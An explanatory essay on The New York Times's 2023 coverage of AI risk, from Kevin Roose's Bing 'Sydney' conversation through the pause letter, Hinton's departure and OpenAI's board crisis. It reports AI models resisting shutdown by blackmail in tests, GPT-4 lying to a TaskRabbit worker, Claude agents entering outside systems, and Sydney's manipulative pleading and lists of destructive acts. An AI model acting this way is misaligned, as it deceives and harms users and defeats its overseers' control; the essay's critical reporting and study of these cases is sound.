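# The New York Times and AI risk in 2023

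## How did a two-hour chat with Bing put AI risk on the front page?

In 2023 the dangers of artificial intelligence became a mainstream news topic, and other outlets, companies and politicians responded to several articles in The New York Times (the Times). One of the earliest was Kevin Roose's February 16 column about a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot had produced text about wanting to be alive, a list of destructive acts and a declaration of love for him. The column went viral, and the Times put the story on its front page.

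### The technology and the newspaper

OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) summarized OpenAI's account of how it builds one. First the model is trained to complete sentences from a large sample of the internet, such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___", and learns grammar, facts and some of the biases in the text. Then human reviewers adjust its behavior according to the company's guidelines. The first-stage text includes fiction and forum arguments as well as reference works, and a model can continue a science fiction story as readily as a news report.

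In early 2023, some people who worried about such systems were concerned with present harms, meaning damage that AI already did or could soon do, such as bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Others were concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, comparably severe loss, usually because future systems become more capable than people and pursue goals that nobody intended. A search engine's chatbot had no obvious connection with existential risk, but Roose made one in his column, though he did not use the word "extinction".

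The Times runs its newsroom and its Opinion department separately. Cade Metz writes news articles about AI for the newsroom. Roose works in the newsroom too, but as a columnist, so he writes The Shift in the first person and can draw conclusions from the events he describes. Ezra Klein writes columns and hosts a podcast for Opinion, where he responded to the Bing story later that month with an argument about the companies' business incentives. The division helps explain the story's prominence, because a newsroom column can run on the front page, where Opinion pieces almost never appear.

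Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced it as an "AI copilot for the web", and Roose at first wrote that it had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. Reports of odd behavior began within days. *Notes from Bing Chat*, a timeline of the launch by the programmer Willison, lists a February 10 article on how users had extracted the chatbot's secret instructions, a February 14 article on its erratic replies to a news story, and Willison's own February 15 article, which has a threat from the chatbot as its title. Roose's later article added a much longer conversation, a complete transcript and the Times's readership.

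### The conversation of February 14

Roose began the chat after a Valentine's Day dinner, once his wife had gone to bed. He told The Ringer a few days later that he had seen other users' screenshots and wanted to test the system's boundaries. The conversation lasted two hours and ran to about 10,000 words, with 61 messages from Roose. The Times published the full transcript alongside his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (February 2023), so readers can check who raised which subject.

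Roose started by asking about the product's secrets. The chatbot refused to give its internal code name, and when he guessed "Sydney", which other users had already made public, it asked how he knew. It also refused to show him its rules, and said it felt good about them and wouldn't change any. He then asked several harmless questions, including what ability it would like to have. It said it would like to see images, and that its first choice would be the Northern Lights.

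In his fifteenth message, Roose introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot's first reply was tame. It summarized Jung from a web search, said it was just a chat mode, and speculated that it might have a shadow self after all. Roose encouraged the speculation, suggesting that such a self might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked the chatbot to "be as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, with a disclaimer: "Please remember that this is not the real me." It produced the famous passage about being tired of life as a chat mode and wanting to be free, powerful and alive only after that disclaimer and the words "If I have a shadow self". The passage also includes the two wishes Roose had suggested, to see images and to change the rules.

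Roose praised the chatbot for being honest and vulnerable and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer. It wrote that it would most like to be human. When he asked what destructive act its shadow self might enjoy, a list appeared, but a stock message about not knowing how to discuss the topic soon replaced it. Roose asked again, as a pure hypothetical, and this time the list stayed: wiping the data on Bing's servers, spreading malware and propaganda, scamming people, and manipulating users into illegal or dangerous acts. He then asked for something darker, an "ultimate fantasy". According to his note in the transcript, the answer included a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes before the safety filter removed it.

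The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose urged it "as a friend" to go on, and it called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to leave it alone. He apologized, and they turned to a lighter topic, its favorite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. It described an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, stock names in cryptography textbooks, and supplied surnames and anecdotes about a ruined cake and an office prank. When Roose said he could not find these people on the companies' websites, it said they used false names with it. He called that unfair and suggested that the engineers were probably scared it would "become too powerful and betray them". His message introduced the theme of an AI turning on its makers, and the chatbot responded by writing about other AI systems that had betrayed their creators.

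By now the chatbot was ending its replies by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. "i trust you and i like you!" he wrote. The chatbot then offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he asked for a secret, "something you've never told anyone". It said that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

Roose asked why, said he didn't believe it, and then spent a dozen messages trying to change the subject. He asked the chatbot about movies, programming languages and its new responsibilities, and told it that he was happily married. It replied that he was not, and that his Valentine's dinner had been boring. Thirteen replies in a row ended with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" He finally asked for help buying a rake and got sensible advice on materials and handles. The chatbot asked whether he wanted to talk about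 something else. He said he didn't but had the feeling that it did, and the declarations of love resumed.

### What Roose told his readers

The column contains more caveats than its reputation suggests. Roose wrote that the chatbot was not sentient, that he had pushed it "out of its comfort zone", and that most people would use it for homework and shopping. He noted that it could only talk about the destructive acts, not carry them out. He also wrote that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions might have made unhinged answers more likely.

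In some places the column still gives a stronger impression than the transcript does. Roose wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere", although he had just told the chatbot that he liked it and asked for its deepest secret. He admitted to "prodding" but left out the request to be unfiltered and the disclaimer about the real self. He also left out Alice, Bob and Carol, three colleagues the chatbot had invented. Readers who knew about them might have discounted its confessions. The column does keep the condition "if it did have a shadow self", but the transcript's headline dropped it and presented the chatbot as saying outright that it wanted to be alive. The filter deleted the messages about the virus and the nuclear codes, so only Roose's summaries of them survive.

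Kevin Roose no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He worried that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harm, and might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts of their own. This worry did not depend on the models being sentient. He ended with a "foreboding feeling" that AI had crossed a threshold.

The conversation is weak evidence for the worry about persuasion, because Sydney's pleading failed to talk Roose out of his marriage. A 2025 Times story provided better evidence. According to a summary on Longreads, a site that recommends long-form journalism, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analyzed three weeks of conversation in which ChatGPT's flattery and encouragement led a man named Allan Brooks to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Roose's assurance that a chatbot could only talk,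 and not carry out dangerous acts, no longer holds for AI in general. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models, running as agents in misconfigured security tests, broke into real outside systems.

### Why the chatbot wrote what it did

Sean McGregor gave the most detailed account of the conversation as role-play in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), a post on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. He compared the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy, who must accept whatever a partner proposes and build on it. Before the chat began, Microsoft's software had given the model a page of hidden instructions. They described a persona named Sydney, who should give positive, entertaining and engaging replies and never reveal that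 name. The model's task was to continue the text formed by those instructions and everything after them. As Roose sent more messages, the text came to be about a chatbot with a dark secret, and darker replies became more likely.

McGregor also supposed that the chatbot's mood changed because the safety filter's stock refusals went into the conversation history as though the model had written them. For a few turns, the model would then continue in the role of someone who had just refused, until further messages from Roose outweighed the refusal. The transcript fits this well. The chatbot asks to be left alone after the second deletion and becomes friendly again after Roose apologizes.

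In McGregor's improv reading, the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online could account for every reply. The last of these is so broad that it is hard to imagine a reply that would count against him. His account is convincing about the conversation's themes, since Roose introduced the shadow self and the frightened engineers. It is much less convincing about the last third, when Roose kept trying to change the subject and the chatbot would not go along. McGregor's answer was that such conversations are common on the internet and that Sydney was primed to get stuck in one.

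Microsoft's blog post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that its designers did not want. Microsoft explained that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the tone of the person asking. The thirteen identical endings look like the repetition that Microsoft described. But Roose brought up Jung in his fifteenth message, just when Microsoft said the problems began, so it is impossible to tell from his transcript how much of the chatbot's behavior came from the length of the session and how much from his questions.

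Bing also turned hostile toward other users without a two-hour chat or any talk of a shadow self. Derek Thompson, who interviewed Roose for The Ringer, recalled a person who had only asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, accused the user of being rude and demanded an apology.

One complaint predated ChatGPT's release. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled what Roose and others had seen. Microsoft acknowledged that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney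 in India in late 2020 but said that the feature used earlier models, so Gupta may not have been talking to the same system as Roose.

Given these cases, poor testing is a serious part of the explanation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be so, but Gupta had described one on the company's own forum eleven weeks before the launch. Microsoft had also faced the problem before. In 2016 it withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot that had begun to post racist and sexist messages soon after its release. At the Bing launch Sarah Bird, who helped lead the company's work on responsible AI, described a new method of using generative tools to look for risks, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* Most plausibly, Roose's prompts determined the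 subject matter, while the hostility and clinging were already in the product and emerged over a long conversation.

In a second post, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply, and said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's was one of them, and under the new limit it would have ended just after the chatbot refused to show him its rules. Bing also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, then to 10 and 120, and then to 15 and 150.

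### Sydney in the training data

Coverage of the episode became part of the internet text that companies use to train later models. Roose wrote in *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (August 2024) that for months readers had sent him screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile at the mention of his name. In the excerpt that Longreads published, a version of Llama 3, a Meta model with no connection to Bing, ended a rant of several paragraphs with "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose thought the systems had come to associate him with the demise of a prominent chatbot and "saw me as a threat". They probably did make that association, but "threat" is a figure of speech. The screenshots are also a skewed sample, because readers had little reason to send him bland responses.

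By 2026, researchers had tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each offering a well-behaved action and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. On scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

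The harmful effect was less robust than the beneficial one. The extra stories of bad AI made no difference on a second set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model with those stories behaved better than the ordinary one, although Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such text that had a lasting harmful effect. The benefit of the good stories persisted through the same training. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the alarming kind. The experiment supports the general idea that models pick up expectations about AI from what people write about it, but it does not measure the effect of one newspaper's coverage.

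Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view after Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had absorbed about how AIs in stories behave. They thought science fiction was the most likely source, which was also one of Roose's guesses in 2023, but they did not trace it. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

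### Hard Fork

Roose also had a weekly Times podcast, Hard Fork, which he hosts with Casey Newton, an independent journalist who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. It began on October 7, 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT was released. Editor & Publisher's launch notice, *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, described a show that would cover subjects such as the metaverse, AI-generated art and the decline of social media with "curiosity and humor". The hosts described it as a smart, casual conversation that might give listeners some reasons for hope.

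Podcasting allowed more doubt than a column does. Roose told Longform, a podcast of interviews with writers, that print pieces feel definitive, whereas on a podcast he could say that he did not know what to make of something and would come back to it in a month. Newton had come to think that listeners enjoy being a little confused.

The Sydney episode, *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (February 2023), came out on February 17, the day after the column. It also covered Elon Musk's Twitter account and the declining quality of online ads. Two days later The Daily, the paper's main news podcast, reran the whole episode as a *Sunday Special* (February 2023), having already had Roose on twice that week to talk about Bing. Within five days of the conversation, the Times had published it as a column, a transcript, a front-page story and several hours of audio.

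In 2023 Hard Fork covered both AI's present harms and larger fears about it, often with people building the technology as guests. In January the cartoonist Sarah Andersen discussed artists' legal fight against generative AI. Kevin Scott and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared in February, shortly before the Sydney column. Altman returned in November, days before OpenAI's board dismissed him. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, came on in March to talk about its chatbot Bard and AI "whiplash". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed in July. Longform's *Episode 544* lists his episode under a title that refers to "the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety" and a Netflix reality show about deepfakes.

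## How did the news pages report the warnings from scientists, companies and governments?

After the Sydney column, most of the newsroom's big stories about AI risk reported other people's warnings. The fairest way to judge these stories is therefore by whether a reader could tell who feared what and who disagreed.

### The pause letter

On March 29 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, released an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that month. Cade Metz and Gregory Schmidt covered the letter the same day in *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (March 2023). News Sniffer, which archives versions of news articles, has two early versions from about an hour apart that differ a good deal.

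The first has eight paragraphs. It names Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two other signatories, and otherwise mostly quotes the letter, which described an "out-of-control race" and called for a government moratorium if the labs would not stop. The only dangers the reporters described in their own words were chatbots' factual errors and their ability to spread misinformation. Readers learned that more than 1,000 people saw "profound risks to society and humanity", but they were given little information about those risks.

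An hour later the article had 22 paragraphs. The new ones explained how large language models work and warned that they make things up with complete confidence. They also described tests that outside researchers had run for OpenAI before GPT-4's release. The researchers got the system to suggest ways of buying illegal guns online and to describe how to make dangerous substances from household items. GPT-4 also used the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a human to solve a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the human asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a visually impaired person. Metz and Schmidt added that after changes by OpenAI, GPT-4 "no longer does these things". They stated this confidently and without a source, although the letter said that not even the creators of such systems can predict them.

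In the second version, Metz and Schmidt also brought up extinction, writing that some of the people who had worried for years belonged to a "vast online community called rationalists or effective altruists", who believed that AI could eventually destroy humanity. This description was rough, because effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and only part of it gives priority to AI risk. But the reporters usefully distinguished these people from Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and academic who had signed the letter and worried more about disinformation and about people relying on chatbots for medical and emotional advice. Neither version quoted an opponent of the letter, and the article's only doubts about it came from Marcus, who said that it was "not perfect" and that companies would be hard to persuade.

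Many other signatories shared Marcus's view. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. Their worries included manipulation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is too small and tilted toward MIT to show what share of all the signatories feared extinction. But the responses do make a signature poor evidence of that fear, as the second version of the article had already suggested.

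Only Marcus raised the practical objection in the article, but Google's Sundar Pichai soon raised it too. He told Hard Fork in March that the pause was "sort of a collective action problem" and that the people who proposed it had probably meant to start a conversation. According to Fortune (2023), Musk himself had not expected anyone to agree to it.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Metz's next major story was about Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked since 1972 on neural networks, the mathematical systems behind today's AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for that work. In *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (May 2023), Metz reported that Hinton had resigned so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and that a part of him regretted his life's work.

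Hinton's immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. In time, he expected AI to upend the job market, perhaps replacing paralegals, personal assistants and translators. In the long term, he feared for humanity. AI systems often learn unexpected behavior from the data they analyze, he said, and this becomes a problem once people let the systems run code they wrote themselves. He also feared autonomous weapons. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away.

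Metz's article gave no odds of extinction, including the 10 to 20 percent often attributed to Hinton. When CBS News had asked Hinton in March about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

Metz gave dissent one sentence in the article, writing that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, called the threat hypothetical. He didn't name or quote any of them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in a statement that the company was committed to responsible AI, but he did not address Hinton's argument. A named opponent would have been easy to find. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of Hinton's Turing Award, told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans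 simply because they were smarter.

On the day the story appeared, Hinton objected on Twitter that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He soon softened his criticism in posts quoted by Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, writing that he might have overreacted, that the Times had great reporters and that he was "just correcting a nuance".

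Metz gave the same reason for the resignation as Hinton did. The problem is probably a later sentence, in which Metz reported that Hinton had not signed the pause letter or a second letter from AI researchers, and that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he quit. A reader would naturally conclude that only his job had kept him from signing. But according to Smithsonian Magazine, Hinton told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because he did not think the United States should stop while countries such as China carried on. He did tell Metz, however, that companies should not scale up the technology further until they knew whether they could control it.

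Other critics pointed to people the story had left out. Google had forced out Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a research paper on AI's social and ethical consequences, and in 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had also raised ethical concerns. Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, collected complaints that Hinton was being praised for warnings that these women had lost their jobs for giving. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and the president of the messaging company Signal, wrote that it was women "who rang the AI alarm years ago". Metz reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but he mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. Readers needed to know about the two dismissals at that point. One Twitter user wrote that Hinton's concerns were the same as Gebru's, which is only partly right.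 Both were concerned about the harms that AI could do soon, but Gebru did not share Hinton's concern about machines that outsmart people.

### One sentence about extinction

The next warning came on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. Kevin Roose reported it in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (May 2023). CAIS had first shown a draft to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then spread through the major AI labs.

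More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also signed. LeCun had not signed by that day, and Roose did not explain why.

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told Roose that the statement was kept to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could all support it. He said a long list of possible interventions "dilutes the message". He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said people wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", an informal and often hostile word for those who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

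The brevity left it to Roose to explain the danger. He named misinformation and the loss of millions of white-collar jobs as fears that large language models had raised, then turned to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. He noted that researchers sometimes did not explain how AI would cause society-wide disruption, but he offered no explanation of his own. Readers learned that many important people feared extinction, but almost nothing about how it might happen. Metz had at least sketched Hinton's reasoning. Roose gave a short paragraph to unnamed skeptics, who called the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers.

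The statement contained no remedies, so most of the remedies in the article came from OpenAI. Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading labs, more technical research and an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licenses for makers of the most advanced models. Roose attributed these ideas clearly. He also mentioned the March letter's call for a pause, but he did not ask any critic of the companies what they would do instead.

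By October, Roose was describing the statement as a letter claiming that the danger of extinction from AI was "akin to pandemics and nuclear weapons", which is a little stronger than what it said. The signatories had asked for the risk to get the same kind of priority as those dangers, and someone can support that while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

### Inside Anthropic

Some signers of the CAIS statement were building the technology they warned about. Roose explored this in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (July 2023), a long feature about Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Anthropic invited Roose to its headquarters after his conversation with Sydney, and he spent several weeks there before it released its chatbot Claude 2.

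Roose had expected optimism but found dread. One unnamed employee said that worry about AI often kept him awake, and another put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 20 percent. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said some people at the company thought AI as capable as a college-educated person might be five to ten years away. The least worried person Roose met was Ben Mann, a co-founder, who said he was "not too concerned". Roose came to think that many of Mann's colleagues were more hopeful than they had first seemed, because they believed AI could be made to follow human values.

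Roose also explained Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used to make Claude less likely to produce harmful answers. The company writes a list of principles, some taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a second AI model judges how well the first follows them and corrects it when necessary, so people don't have to judge every answer. Roose admitted that he had "no clue if it works". In his tests, Claude performed about as well as its rivals, with slightly stronger guardrails, and lectured him whenever he tried to make it misbehave.

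Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to Anthropic's work, saying that if a developer really believes language models carry existential risk, the responsible course is to stop building more advanced ones. Amodei gave Roose three replies. First, researchers need the most capable models to study the dangers of those models, and a company that never releases anything leaves the public with less safe products. Second, some advances bring both danger and protection, since a model that understands language better is also better at detecting when it is breaking its own rules. Third, if every conscientious person refused to build AI, only less conscientious people would build it.

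Roose found the last argument the weakest. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad one, and it depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure as competition grew. The same worry applies to the first argument, because a lab that needs the most capable models in order to study them must also keep up with its rivals. Roose wrote that Anthropic reportedly wanted to raise as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. The tension remains. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, according to a Fortune report that month on its share structure, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

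Roose ended by wondering whether the technology industry could use "a little more doomerism". That conclusion was flattering to Anthropic, which had invited him in and whose reputation for caution, by his account, had strengthened its influence with lawmakers. But he also described the company's many ties to effective altruism, including more than $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was awaiting trial for fraud. And he mentioned the suspicion that labs were stoking fear to advertise their products.

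### Governments respond

Lawmakers were listening to the same few executives. Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16. Cecilia Kang reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing* (May 2023) that he had a friendly audience and largely agreed with the senators on the need for regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Times it was "such an irony" that the people voicing concern about harm were rushing to market the system responsible for it.

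Later events have supported her suspicion. In 2023 Altman's first recommendation was a new agency to license powerful AI. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) covered the same testimony.

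In September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer brought more than a dozen technology executives to Washington for a three-hour private meeting with lawmakers. Kang's *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge 'Getting This Right' With A.I.* (September 2023) presented the meeting as a display of the industry's power as well as a discussion of risk. Musk warned of danger to civilization, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for open AI systems. Bill Gates and Anthropic's Jack Clark worried that people could strip the safeguards from such systems, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the meeting being private. Sánchez (2023), who summarized the article in Spanish for a Mexican university website, complained that it made the meeting seem mainly about AI's risks, and said readers should keep in mind the industry's close ties to the Pentagon. His point about emphasis is fair, though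 his own summary includes the head of Palantir, a data company, urging the government to support AI for defense.

President Biden issued his executive order on October 30. In *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (October 2023), David Sanger and Cecilia Kang reported that it required companies to test the most advanced systems for their potential to help make biological or nuclear weapons and to report the results. They also made clear that the order did little about disinformation from existing chatbots and that some of its directives were unenforceable. Roose viewed the order more favorably in *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril* (October 2023), writing that it had something for almost everyone. People who feared extinction got reporting requirements for models trained with more than 100 septillion (10²⁶) computing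 operations. Researchers worried about present harms got measures against algorithmic discrimination, and the companies were relieved that they would not need a license to train large models. He thought the order offered the clearest guardrails the country was likely to get "for the foreseeable future". President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Two days after the order, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Adam Satariano and Megan Specia's report first appeared under a milder headline, which began "Can Global Leaders Get a Handle on A.I.?" and called the summit a start. About two hours later, the headline was *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm* (November 2023). The new headline was accurate, since 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration that used the word "catastrophic". Satariano and Specia also reported that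 the declaration set no specific policy goals, that some analysts expected more symbolism than substance, and that Biden and the leaders of France and Germany had stayed away. The version in The San Juan Daily Star, a Puerto Rican newspaper, lacked the analysts' doubts and any mention of the three leaders' absence.

In December 2023 the Times judged governments more harshly. *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms* said they were falling behind because the technology moved fast and their institutions were slow and knew little about it. European officials had called their 2021 draft law "future proof", but it did not mention the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had sent them 20 pages of comments on an earlier draft, and said that its list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in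 the first half of the year, but Congress passed no AI legislation. The White House obtained voluntary promises of outside safety testing from AI companies, most of which were already doing it. The Times concluded that the Bletchley summit had produced "a deal to keep talking".

The Times quoted Andrea Renda, a European researcher who feared that the EU's AI law might be "prehistorical" by the time it took effect. Under the law, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

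## How did the Times cover OpenAI's crisis, and why did it sue the company?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a commercial company to raise the money it needed to build large AI models. The nonprofit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", so it could fire the chief executive even if investors lost a lot of money as a result. The board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed within five days to take him back. The Times's explanation of the firing changed considerably over the next three weeks, and the paper sued OpenAI before the end of the year.

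### Five days in November

On December 9, Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023) published the Times's fullest account, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, based on interviews with more than 25 people. Four of the six directors had voted to remove Altman on a 15-minute video call on November 16. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members: Helen Toner of Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation and Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora. The next day Altman joined a call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting to meet only Sutskever. When the four told him he had been removed, he asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but he changed his mind within hours.

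The board said publicly only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". That afternoon the directors told about 15 executives that he had lied to the board, but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. In the December reconstruction, Toner replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Ezra Klein's column had quoted her as saying, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Because the two quotations differ, the exact wording is best treated as somebody's recollection.

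Over the weekend the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, told the board that she could not continue, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman unless the board resigned. Late on November 21 Altman got his job back, without a board seat and with a promise of an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

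Hard Fork interviewed Altman on November 15, two days before the firing. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that Altman had suggested talking about AI's long-term future, and that the hosts had asked him about copyright, open-source development and worst-case scenarios. The hosts released the interview in an emergency episode on November 20, so listeners heard Altman at length while the directors said almost nothing. Newton thought the board's silence had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story".

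### From fear to distrust

Metz's first long explanation, *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI* (November 2023), came out the day after the firing. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he increasingly feared that the technology was dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. Metz noted Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism and concluded that the vote showed the influence of "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of AI". This explanation fits poorly with two other details he reported, that Sutskever resented what he saw as his diminished role at the company and that a message to employees had said the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with financial, business, safety or security practices.

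The message is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Platformer, it came from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had no vote on the board. Shear was better placed to know, because the directors had just hired him. He wrote that they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", which doesn't rule out a general disagreement.

On November 21 Metz, Mickle and Isaac gave a different explanation in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (November 2023). Altman and the directors had been quarreling for more than a year. The board had shrunk from nine members to six, and the remaining six vetted four candidates for one vacancy but could not agree on any of them. In October, Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product and mentioned the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to provoke.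 Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, discussed removing her from the board, but soon afterward Sutskever sided with her against Altman.

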